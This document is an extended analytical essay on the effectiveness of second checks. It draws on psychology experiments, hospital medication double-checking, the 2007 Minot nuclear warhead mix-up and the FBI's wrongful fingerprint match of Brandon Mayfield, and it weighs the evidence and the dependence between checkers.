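Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch replaced the first checker with a robot arm. Their 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked components, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received boards on which the robot had supposedly marked the defects. These marks were scripted too, so that the robot appeared to find all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session and miss 5 of the 24 in the last.

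The two groups seemed to put in the same effort. Both sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds a board to 11, and both uncovered around nine tenths of each board. But of the five defects that the robot missed, students working with the robot found 3.30 on average, while students working alone found 4.23. The miss rate was therefore 34% with the robot and 15% without it.

The researchers suggest that students working with the robot kept moving the mouse as before but paid less attention to what they uncovered. They cite an earlier experiment in which people opened the readings that would have revealed a fault, but missed it and couldn't say afterwards what the readings were. If this is right, the time a reviewer spends on a document is a poor guide to how carefully they checked it.

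The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. The comparison of effort left out the last quarter of the session, the only part in which the robot missed anything, so it can't rule out that students working with the robot searched less thoroughly then. The reported *p*-value for the difference in defects found, 0.029, appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07.

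Loafing may not be the right explanation either. People tend to miss things that rarely occur, which Cymek calls the low-prevalence effect. By the last quarter, students working alone had come across dozens of defects, while those working with the robot had not seen a single unmarked one and had good reason not to expect any. Every good first check has this effect, because it leaves fewer errors for the next person to find.

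Airports counter the low-prevalence effect by adding images of fake weapons to some X-rays of luggage. An office could also use planted errors to count how many each checker catches and give the individual feedback that improved performance in the 2018 experiments. Without planted errors, it usually learns what a reviewer missed only when the error causes trouble.

Although students missed more when they worked with the robot, each pair did far better than a student alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and students found an average of 3.3 of the remaining five. Together they found about 94, or 98%, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 80%. If students paired with the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, they would have found about one more defect in the whole session.

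### Working apart or working together

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, asked 198 participants, working in pairs, to spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation of rail control. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants also did better when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine them. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

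The sample is much larger than in the Berlin experiments, and the result supports keeping checkers apart. But every participant had a partner, so we can't tell whether either kind of pair did better than one person. The cause is also unclear. People who check together may each leave some of the work to the other, or one may call a train correctly routed before the other has looked, which would be anchoring.

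### Students, strangers and low stakes

Most participants in these experiments were students doing an unfamiliar task for 30 to 90 minutes, and missing a letter E harmed no one. In Berlin they took part for course credit or 15 to 20 euros, often with a stranger, and sometimes their partner's work was scripted.

The low stakes in these experiments may lead people to loaf more than they would at work, where a missed error may injure a patient or lead to someone losing their job. But participants also know that researchers are recording what they do, which discourages loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch think the effect may be larger in real workplaces for this reason. Both arguments are reasonable, and these experiments can't show which matters more.

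The scripted partners probably had a stronger influence on the results. Cymek made them highly reliable on purpose, because people loaf more when a colleague does well. Few real reviewers are right for three quarters of a session and then miss everything. Colleagues who make visible mistakes can have the opposite effect. In earlier experiments on social compensation, people worked harder to make up for a weak partner. A second reviewer in an office could therefore read more carefully after a mediocre first review than after an excellent one.

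Small samples also limit the encouraging results. Cymek planned the blind 2024 experiment, with about 20 people per group, to detect only large differences, so it could have missed a modest loss of effort. Her finding that blind checkers don't loaf therefore has the same weakness as the 2016 finding that pairs gain nothing. The 2024 evidence that pairs found more Es than individuals is stronger, because the difference was clear even with so few people.

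None of these researchers reported that pairs did worse than a person who knew they were the only checker. In the least favourable experiments, adding a second person did not measurably improve the results. But most of the tasks were visual searches or instrument checks, in which anyone who looks closely at the right place has a good chance of seeing the problem. We can learn much less from these experiments about errors that a reviewer can read carefully and still think are correct.

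## Double-checking of medicines by hospital nurses

In many hospitals, a nurse must have a colleague check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Unlike most of the laboratory volunteers, nurses know their task well, and an error they miss can injure someone. According to *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), the practice dates from the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering, and it then spread around the world without anyone testing whether it reduced errors on the wards. Johanna Westbrook, who directs a health safety research centre at Macquarie University in Sydney, has since led two studies that test it.

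Hospitals have a second nurse check medicines to catch mistakes and, for some drugs, also to prevent theft. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. All 82 required a second check for controlled drugs such as opioids, which staff might steal. About three quarters also required one for intravenous drugs and for all medicines given to children, where the main worry is a mistake.

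### How to check a dose independently

Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic at 7 mg per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg, and the vial contains 40 mg per millilitre. The first nurse works out that the child needs 84 mg and draws up 2.1 mL. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and the child's weight from the chart, checks when the child last had the drug, and calculates the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. The second nurse looks at the vial's label and the amount in the syringe only after doing this. Both nurses also confirm that they have the right child and, if a pump will deliver the drug, that its rate is correct.

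Now suppose the first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, draws up 3.7 mL, and tells the colleague, "This is 147 mg, so 3.7 mL." In this primed check, the colleague correctly divides 147 by 40, gets about 3.7 and agrees, even though the dose is 75% too high. A colleague who started from the chart would have expected 2.1 mL.

Halligan and colleagues found that 63% of the hospital trust policies they reviewed required an independent check, but only 26% described how to do one or why independence mattered. One medication safety officer told them that nurses tend to ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

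### Required checks at a Sydney children's hospital

In 2016, Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded what each nurse gave and how the nurses checked it. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the patients' charts. Any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except giving a dose at the wrong time.

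The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, but nurses did one for only 36 (1%). They did a primed check for 3,296 doses (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231 (6.5%). They almost always involved a colleague, as the rule required, but the check was almost never independent. The policy explained independence in detail and included a flow chart, so vague wording wasn't the cause, though some nurses may not have read it.

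The researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. After they allowed for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The potential severity of the errors didn't differ clearly either. This is good evidence against a large benefit but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because only 231 doses went without a full double check, and some of those had received part of one.

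The study's definitions may also understate the benefit of double-checking. A colleague who compares the drug and dose with the chart can't stop a nurse from injecting too fast a few minutes later, but the study still counts that as an error. The observers recorded a check as primed if one nurse told the other even a single detail, so the category includes some checks that were nearly independent. Independent checks were too rare for the team to measure their effect.

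### Optional checks and the problem of selection

For another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, the hospital let nurses decide whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 doses, about a quarter. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and after adjustment the odds of an error were 29% lower with a check (95% confidence interval 5% to 46%). Most of the difference came from wrong-dose errors.

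The doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors, even though the checks were no better than usual and only seven of the 416 were independent. Either a primed check can help in some circumstances, or these doses would have had fewer errors anyway.

Selection could easily produce such a result. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking. Nurses who find a colleague to check their work when no rule requires it may also be more careful in general. The researchers adjusted for many recorded factors, including experience, but had no measure of how careful a nurse was.

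Selection could also hide part of a real benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for more checks, and if they asked mainly about doses they were unsure of, the checked doses were harder than the rest. Doubt may also make a check more useful, because a nurse who is unsure about a decimal point can direct a colleague to it. When a rule requires two nurses to check the twentieth routine dose of a shift, neither has much reason to expect a problem.

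### Trials with planted errors

Researchers can remove the selection problem by assigning second checks themselves instead of leaving the choice to nurses. Two trials have done this in simulated wards, using planted errors.

*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared 21 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses assigned to double-check medicines with 22 pairs assigned to single-check. Each pair treated a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every double-checking pair noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs. But only 7 of the 21 double-checking pairs (33%) noticed that a dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 2 of the 22 single-checking pairs (9%).

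The wrong-vial result is clear even with so few pairs. The dosing result is less certain, because Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. The trial may understate both benefits, because four of the single-checking pairs double-checked anyway. But some second nurses made matters worse by rushing their colleague or by wrongly reassuring a colleague who had noticed something wrong.

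A nurse can compare a vial with an order by reading two labels, but checking a dose requires finding the patient's weight and redoing a calculation. People in the rail simulation also did better when they only had to match information.

The Macquarie trial, which Westbrook's team published on March 13, 2026, was the first to test whether independent double checks find more errors than single checks. The researchers ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. Altogether, the nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error.

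The last column of the table applies the product rule to the single-check rates.

| | Single check | Double check | Double check predicted by the product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong vial (Douglass and colleagues) | 54% | 100% | 79% |
| Wrong dose (Douglass and colleagues) | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Macquarie trial, all nurses | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Macquarie trial, under 5 years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
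| Macquarie trial, 5 years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

The pairs in the 2018 trial did better than the product rule predicts. This may be chance, since each group had about 20 pairs, or the nurses may have looked more carefully because a colleague was about to check. In the Macquarie trial, double checks also found more errors overall, but the gain was about half of what the rule predicts.

Nearly all of the gain came from experienced nurses. Their double checks found almost as many errors as the product rule predicts, so one nurse's misses must have been nearly unrelated to the other's. Less experienced nurses found no more errors with a double check. Their detection rate fell from 73% to 67%, but the fall isn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that the second check did harm. Any benefit to this group was probably small.

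Less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If they found 73% alone, they found about 58% as first checker, so their miss rate rose from 27% to about 42%. This is a large drop in effort, but the miss rate is still below the break-even rate of 52%. If the second nurse had also missed 42%, independently of the first, the pair would have missed about 18% of errors. They actually missed 33%, so the second nurse caught only about a fifth of the errors that the first had missed, a conditional miss rate of nearly 0.8.

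Anchoring is an unlikely explanation because the nurses had to check separately. The second nurse may have relied on the first too, in which case more effort would help. Or the remaining errors may have been hard for both nurses to recognise, in which case only better knowledge of the medicines would help.

Westbrook's 2026 article on the same trial reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This presumably refers to each first checker's own performance, since pairs together detected a higher proportion of the errors than nurses checking alone.

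Errors were also far more common in the trial than serious errors are on a ward, where a nurse may double-check for weeks without finding anything dangerous. Given the low-prevalence effect, both kinds of check probably catch less in practice. An independent double check took five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do it on a busy ward.

### Why nurses rarely check independently

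Earlier research doesn't show whether independent checks work, because most of it didn't record whether the checks were independent. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The review found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm.

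Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies to find out why nurses skip some required double checks. The studies reported that nurses did between 52% and 97% of these checks. The main causes of missed checks were interruptions, heavy workload, crowded medicine rooms, a belief that the risk of error was low, and having no second nurse available. Some junior nurses were also reluctant to question a senior colleague.

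Nurses skip some parts of the check more than others. In a British children's hospital covered by the review, they double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but independently checked fewer than a third of dose calculations. In the 2018 trial, a single nurse was most likely to miss dose-calculation errors. Another study in the review found that new nurses double-checked 97% of designated medicines in the medicine room but only 80% at the bedside, where they had to bring a colleague.

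A ward's layout can prevent a proper check. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) spent 230 hours observing three English children's wards for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*. The medicine rooms were too small for everyone who needed to work in them, and in one, a computer trolley took up the space where a second nurse would have stood. Staff prepared most medicines at the nurses' station instead, where alarms, phone calls and parents' questions interrupted them.

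But a proper workspace doesn't guarantee a thorough check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. In another simulation, described in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had occurred before the nurses began their double check, and all 29 reached the patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and still didn't recognise it. If the nurses had checked every step, they could have caught some of the other 15 errors, but they would probably still have missed these 14.

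### Selective checks or more time for patients

In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for that nurse. The average was 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs and 5.5 for others. For a hospital that gives about 1,800 doses a day, Westbrook's team estimated that second checks took 133 nursing hours a day and cost A$2.7 million a year. Her 2026 article puts the figures at about 300 hours a day and A$4.5 million a year for a hospital that gives more than 3,000 doses a day.

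Whether double-checking is a good use of time depends heavily on which errors we count. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. If the optional checks in Sydney caused the drop from 37 to 29 errors per 100 doses, preventing one error took only about 80 minutes. The older study found a few errors per 1,000 doses and the Sydney observers found hundreds, so they must have counted very different things. Neither figure measures the time needed to prevent an injury.

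Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Nurses could spend the time saved watching for signs that a patient is getting worse, and patients would wait less for pain relief and urgent antibiotics. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that replaced double checks of high-risk drugs with single checks. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, staff found no increase in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay. This result is more reassuring about serious harm than about ordinary mistakes, because nurses can't report errors they don't notice.

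*Independent Double Checks*, from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), is the best-known case for keeping some checks. It recommends them only for carefully chosen tasks, such as programming a pump for a dangerous drug, and opposes requiring them for all children or all high-risk drugs. ISMP says that barcode scanning is better at confirming the right drug and patient, and that too many double checks leave nurses without time to do any of them properly.

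ISMP supports its case with studies in which independent checks caught up to 95% of errors. But the 95% results come largely from pharmacy work, and counting what the second person caught doesn't show whether the first became less careful. A simulation ISMP cites is more useful for wards because it concerns what the second nurse is told to check. Second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors using a checklist that didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80% using one that did.

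ISMP also gives an example of misplaced checks. Chemotherapy doses often depend on the patient's body surface area. A hospital may have the prescriber calculate this area, the electronic record recalculate it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists confirm it, but have nobody check that the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. ISMP would drop the nurse's recalculation and have someone check the day instead.

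Nurses may resist giving up double-checking even if it catches few errors. Halligan and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt reassured by sharing responsibility with a colleague. That reassurance may be good for staff, but it can also make each nurse less careful. A five-year NHS research programme began in January 2025. It aims to develop a safe way of single-checking and find out whether this saves money without harming more patients (Halligan, 2025).

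ISMP and Westbrook agree that hospitals require too many double checks, but they disagree about whether to keep a short list of compulsory ones or leave the choice to nurses. In Westbrook's own studies, newer nurses at the Sydney hospital were more likely to ask for an optional check, but only experienced nurses in the Macquarie trial clearly benefited from one. If hospitals relied on nurses' judgement alone, the nurses who would gain most from a second check might be the least likely to ask for it.

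## Two-person checks in nuclear work and the Minot flight of 2007

The American military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, so that neither can steal or tamper with it unobserved. Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, describes how this worked in 2007 at the weapon shelters of Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. One member of the team, the "sole vouching authority", controlled the only entrance, let in authorised people and kept count of them. The first two went in together.

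To prevent sabotage, the second person has to be present, alert and able to recognise tampering. At Minot, the first two people to enter a missile shelter also had to check what was inside each missile, and two people can watch each other without doing that. On August 29, 2007, a team entered one of these shelters and towed out six nuclear warheads by mistake.

### Checks in nuclear plants

Second checks in nuclear plants are mostly meant to catch honest mistakes, such as closing the wrong valve. Watson and Sides quote definitions of these checks from the US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), a reference for staff across the department.

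The handbook also defines concurrent verification, in addition to the peer check before an action and the independent verification after it. When a technician closes a valve, for example, a colleague stands alongside, and each of them separately confirms the valve's condition before, during and after the action. This is more formal than a peer check and is used for actions where a wrong setting would lead to harm. The colleague can stop an error before it happens and also makes a separate judgement, although two people at the same valve can still influence each other.

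Watson and Sides found that staff at a British nuclear operator disagreed about what such terms meant, and that its procedures used them inconsistently. Once the two-person checks had become routine, staff also took other safety-critical checks less seriously, especially independent verification. A weak check can therefore do harm even if nobody relies on its result, because it can lead staff to treat a stronger check as a formality.

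### How six warheads left Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was flying cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana under the wings of B-52 bombers. Each bomber carried two pylons, with six missiles on each. Before a flight, staff at Minot had to replace the nuclear warheads with inert payloads. The missiles looked the same from outside with either payload, and the base kept both kinds in the same shelters.

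The original plan for the August 30 flight named pylons GZ203 and GZ377. In mid-August, someone in weapons maintenance replaced GZ203 with GZ358, whose parts were closer to expiring. Staff prepared GZ358 and corrected the detailed list of jobs, but not the slides supervisors used in meetings. The following week's schedule again listed GZ203, which still carried six warheads.

According to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, the team opening the shelter, the tow crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have separately checked the payload before take-off. The table also lists other chances to catch the error, most of them identified in Raaberg's investigation.

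| Check | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly schedule | Supervisors and the munitions operations officer | They approved the slides without going through the full schedule |
| Payload of every missile in the shelter | The team that opened it | They spent about 22 minutes there, too little for a full check of five loaded pylons |
| Payload before towing | The tow driver | He towed the pylon without checking; some drivers relied on the opening team's check |
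| Signs marking an inert load | The whole handling team | Nobody noticed that GZ203 had no signs, although GZ377 had two |
| Pylon's status in the tracking software | The munitions controller | He allowed the move without looking it up, and said nobody had trained him to do so |
| Payload on arrival at the aircraft | The crew chief | The check didn't take place; neither report explains why |
| Payload of all 12 missiles before flight | The instructor radar navigator | The navigator looked at one missile, on the pylon with inert payloads |
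| Record of the pre-flight inspection | The aircraft commander | The commander didn't make sure that the aircraft's forms recorded it |

The shelter team's check should have taken about 45 minutes, according to the Defense Science Board. To identify a payload, someone had to shine a flashlight through a small window in the missile and read the label inside. One member of the team later said he had told two others to check GZ203, but one of them, who was new to the job, denied it. Another member had seen nobody with a flashlight or a checklist, so he asked whether the pylon was "good to go", and a colleague said it was.

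One person at Minot did raise the alarm. On the morning of the move, the chief of the maintenance bay where staff prepared pylons for the flights told the assistant head of the weapons-handling section by phone that pylon GZ203 had never been through her shop. He checked a schedule that didn't list GZ203, then called the team chief at the shelter, who told him he had the wrong schedule. A second schedule and a whiteboard both listed the pylon, so he let the move continue and never called her back.

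The whiteboard seemed to confirm the schedule, but a supervisor had copied its contents from notes taken at a meeting that used the faulty slides. The bay chief's only independent evidence was what he knew from the work itself. Raaberg was certain she would have stopped the operation if he had called back. A second reviewer's success therefore depends partly on whether anyone acts on an objection, which is easy to overlook in an experiment that counts detected errors.

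The B-52 flew to Barksdale the next day. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the missiles sat on the ramp for nine hours before a Barksdale crew came to tow them away, checked the payloads and found the warheads. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the committee's chairman said that more than 36 hours had passed before anyone noticed the warheads were missing. Raaberg estimated at the hearing that 25 people had failed to carry out a duty.

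Bombers carrying nuclear weapons normally get extra guards on the flight line, but this one had none at Minot because everyone thought the missiles were inert. When the checkers failed to identify the payload, they also removed some of the protection against theft.

### Why nobody looked

The warheads were much easier to recognise than the error in Citibank's Revlon payment, which the approvers missed because they looked at the right screen but misunderstood it. A label inside each missile identified its payload, and any of the four payload checks would have stopped the flight if the person responsible had read the labels on GZ203.

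The Minot crews skipped the check largely because they expected the missiles to be inert, which made it seem unnecessary. The driver who towed GZ377 told investigators he had been sure his load was inert. The Barksdale tow crew presumably expected inert missiles too, but they found the warheads because they followed the procedure.

Reliance on colleagues explains more. Raaberg found that people throughout the squadron assumed others were doing their jobs, and summed up the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification". This looks like diffusion of responsibility, but an investigation, unlike a laboratory experiment, can't separate that from poor training or haste.

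Training was partly to blame for the navigator's spot check. The navigator said the crew had learned to look at only one missile, and some members of the Barksdale squadron said this was a habit there. One pylon carried only warheads and the other only inert payloads, so checking one missile at random had an even chance of finding the error, while checking one on each pylon would certainly have found it. Most witnesses agreed that even a spot check should cover both pylons.

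Staff had also gradually weakened the procedures. The Defense Science Board found that tow crews had begun hitching up pylons before the shelter check was finished. Earlier crews had marked inert loads with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 Minot was using ordinary paper. Some crews didn't think the instruction to "verify which payload is installed" required them to look.

At one time, bomber crews also had to confirm the weapons' serial numbers and sign a form whenever the weapons changed hands. The Air Force had dropped this requirement for bombers but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles. Recording a serial number, like retyping a payment amount, makes the checker produce information instead of just agreeing with it. The board recommended bringing the form back. It also recommended storing nuclear and inert missiles in separate buildings, which would make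 a mix-up less likely.

Major inspections had shown little sign of trouble at Minot. Its bomber wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003, over an error in loading a missile. The Air Force later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that units could know about such inspections as much as 18 months in advance and often put forward their best people. A surprise test in June 2007 revealed more, when a two-person handling crew failed an evaluation of how they entered a shelter and checked its missiles. The sergeant on that crew did the same job on August 29.

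### Estimating how much the second check depends on the first

Nuclear risk analysts have a standard way to account for checkers who influence each other. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 reliability handbook, written for the American nuclear regulator, gives five formulas for the chance that a second person fails when the first has failed. The basic failure rate, *N*, is how often the second person would fail without the first person's influence.

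The last two columns of the table assume that each person alone misses 10% of errors.

| Dependence | Formula | Second person's conditional miss rate | Pair's total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages of independence and complete dependence. With low dependence, the second person is certain to repeat the first person's failure one time in 20 and acts independently the other 19 times. The failure is certain to be repeated one time in seven with moderate dependence and one time in two with high dependence.

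The second person's chance of missing an error that the first person missed can't fall below 5% with low dependence or 50% with high dependence, however capable the second person is. This matters most when individuals are very reliable. If each person alone misses one error in 1,000, even low dependence makes the pair about 50 times as likely to miss an error as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict.

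Analysts use judgement to assign the level of dependence, considering factors such as how closely the two people work together in time and place. Choosing high rather than low dependence nearly quadruples the estimated total miss rate.

Measured results can show where real pairs fall on this scale. In Cymek's blind search experiment, second inspectors missed 54% of all targets and about 58% of those their partner had missed. That puts them between low and moderate dependence, which predict 56% and 61% for a basic rate of 54%. The less experienced nurses in the Macquarie trial had a conditional miss rate of nearly 80%, which puts them between high and complete dependence. The procedure required them to check separately, but an analyst who assumed low dependence for that reason would have been far too optimistic.

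The formulas also show how much dependence can weaken a series of checks. Suppose each of Minot's four payload checks, on its own, would miss a loaded pylon one time in ten. All four would miss it one time in 10,000 if they were independent, but about one time in 60 if each was highly dependent on the one before.

### Sagan's warning about adding people

Three years before the Minot flight, Sagan warned that adding guards can make nuclear sites less secure. Cymek and colleagues cite his calculation about reduced effort, in which each person becomes about 15% less reliable as others join. The harm depends on how reliable one person is alone. The table below uses invented starting miss rates and assumes that everyone's chance of detecting a problem falls by 15% with each additional person, while their lapses remain unrelated.

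| People checking | Team's miss rate if one person alone misses 20% | If one alone misses 5% | If one alone misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 9.3% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

If one person misses 20% of problems, even a team of eight does better than one person. If one person misses 5%, eight people do slightly worse than one. If one person misses only 1%, adding a second person more than doubles the miss rate. Organisations that guard nuclear weapons want people this reliable, so they have the most to lose if a second person makes the first less careful.

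The 15% figure is the weak point, because the loss from adding a second person depends heavily on how the organisation arranges the check. The loss ranged from about a quarter in the 2016 Berlin experiment to nothing measurable in some sequential experiments with blind checks. None of these experiments tested the effect of adding a fourth or eighth person.

Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, commented on Sagan's article using a case in which two pilots had to identify a pair of helicopters. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently, but couldn't see clearly and reported only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

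In his reply to Sagan, Bunn added other pitfalls, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cited evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that this was happening at some American nuclear plants after regulators ordered tighter security in response to the September 11 attacks. But a larger force can also post guards in pairs, which protects against a disloyal guard in a way that one very careful guard can't.

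Minot supports Sagan's account of how people come to rely on each other, but it doesn't show that fewer checks would have been safer. Nobody knows how one person solely responsible for reading the labels would have performed. The investigations also began with a failure, so they can't show how many wrong pylons the same checks had caught before.

### What studies outside healthcare found

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for quantitative studies outside healthcare. They found only nine, most of fair quality. Two were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. None came from the nuclear industry. In all nine, two people were no better than one at detecting errors.

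This is good reason to doubt that a second check always brings a large gain, but it isn't strong evidence that the gain is usually zero. Small experiments often can't tell a moderate improvement from chance, as the 2016 Berlin experiment showed. The review also predates Cymek's blind search experiment, in which pairs clearly did better than people working alone.

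## Fingerprint verification and the wrongful arrest of Brandon Mayfield

In 2004, an FBI fingerprint examiner wrongly matched a print from a terrorist attack in Spain to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and a second examiner confirmed the match, as the rules required. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody because of the mistake. The second examiner did study the print, whereas most of the people who should have checked the missiles at Minot never read the labels. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, is the main account of what happened.

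The FBI required a second examiner to verify every fingerprint identification. The verifier compared the crime-scene print with the suspect's known print, but already knew that a colleague had declared a match and was therefore primed to find one. Officially, the verifier did not know which features the colleague had relied on.

### From a plastic bag in Madrid to an arrest in Oregon

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI images of fingerprints, including one from the bag. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, searched for a match to the print from the bag in databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. One search produced 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, whose prints were on file from a teenage arrest, ranked fourth, and on March 16 Green concluded that the print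 came from Mayfield's left index finger.

Green's unit chief, Michael Wieners, looked at the two prints and thought the match was good. He asked John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, to verify it. Massey waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before confirming the match on March 19. Another unit chief then reviewed the written report, but only for its format and required contents.

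The upper left part of the print didn't match Mayfield's. Green attributed the mismatch to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else. Wieners said later that this area gave him "heartburn from the get-go", but he accepted Green's explanation. Two more FBI examiners looked at the prints informally. One found the comparison too difficult for the time he had. The other noticed several differences and didn't accept the separate-touch explanation, but at most mentioned his concerns in passing.

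On April 13, the Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI laboratory said it was absolutely confident in the match. Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the match, and the Spanish agreed to look again. After reporters began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6 as a material witness. In its affidavit, the FBI told the judge that both Wieners and Massey had verified a "100% identification", though Wieners had not done a complete examination of his own.

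The judge appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had chosen from three names the FBI laboratory suggested. On May 19, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian, whose finger also matched the troublesome upper left part of the print.

| Who compared the print with Mayfield's | What they knew beforehand | Conclusion |
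|---|---|---|
| Green | The computer had listed Mayfield among 20 candidates | Match |
| Wieners | Green thought he had found a match | Match, without a complete examination |
| Massey | An FBI examiner had declared a match | Match |
| Moses | The FBI had declared a match | Match |
| Spanish teams, on re-examination | The FBI had declared a match and defended it in person | No match |

Only Green reached his conclusion without knowing anyone else's. The affidavit named three examiners, and Moses then gave the judge a fourth opinion, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than if four examiners had reached the same answer separately.

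The FBI struggled to abandon its identification of Mayfield even after it had Daoud's prints. Wieners soon suspected that the Spanish were right, but he doubted his own objectivity and kept quiet. Green still favoured Mayfield as the source. After working through the night of May 23, four examiners declared the print unusable for identification, and the laboratory didn't formally identify Daoud as the source of the print until July.

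### Similar prints, poor method or poor verification

The Inspector General blamed the error first on an unusual similarity between Mayfield's and Daoud's fingerprints. Ten of the features that the FBI used to identify Mayfield also fitted Daoud. A database search makes such coincidences more likely, because the computer looks for the closest prints on file even if the right person's are missing, as Daoud's were.

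But the prints weren't identical, and a more rigorous comparison could have prevented the mistake. After Green found about ten similar features, he began to see others in the blurred print only because they were in Mayfield's. The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores, but none of these matched Daoud's finger. Under the FBI's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation should have ruled out a match. The examiners had an explanation for each difference, but the match depended on too many of these explanations.

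The Inspector General didn't find enough evidence that the verification procedure had contributed to the error. Massey refused an interview, and the rules had required him to record only the word "verified", his signature and the date. He didn't depend on Green for work or promotion, and colleagues said he wouldn't let another examiner's opinion sway him. Moses, who had no FBI colleague to offend, reached the same conclusion as Massey.

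Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. He faced no pressure from colleagues, but he knew that the FBI had declared a match, and a conscientious expert can reasonably treat the FBI's conclusion as evidence. Wieners admitted that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his review.

There were other signs that verification wasn't stopping many errors. Wieners had not had to settle any disagreements between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Either the first examiners were almost always right, or the verifiers rarely said when they disagreed. If a verifier refused to confirm a match, a supervisor had to resolve the dispute and might decide that the examiner or the verifier had made an error.

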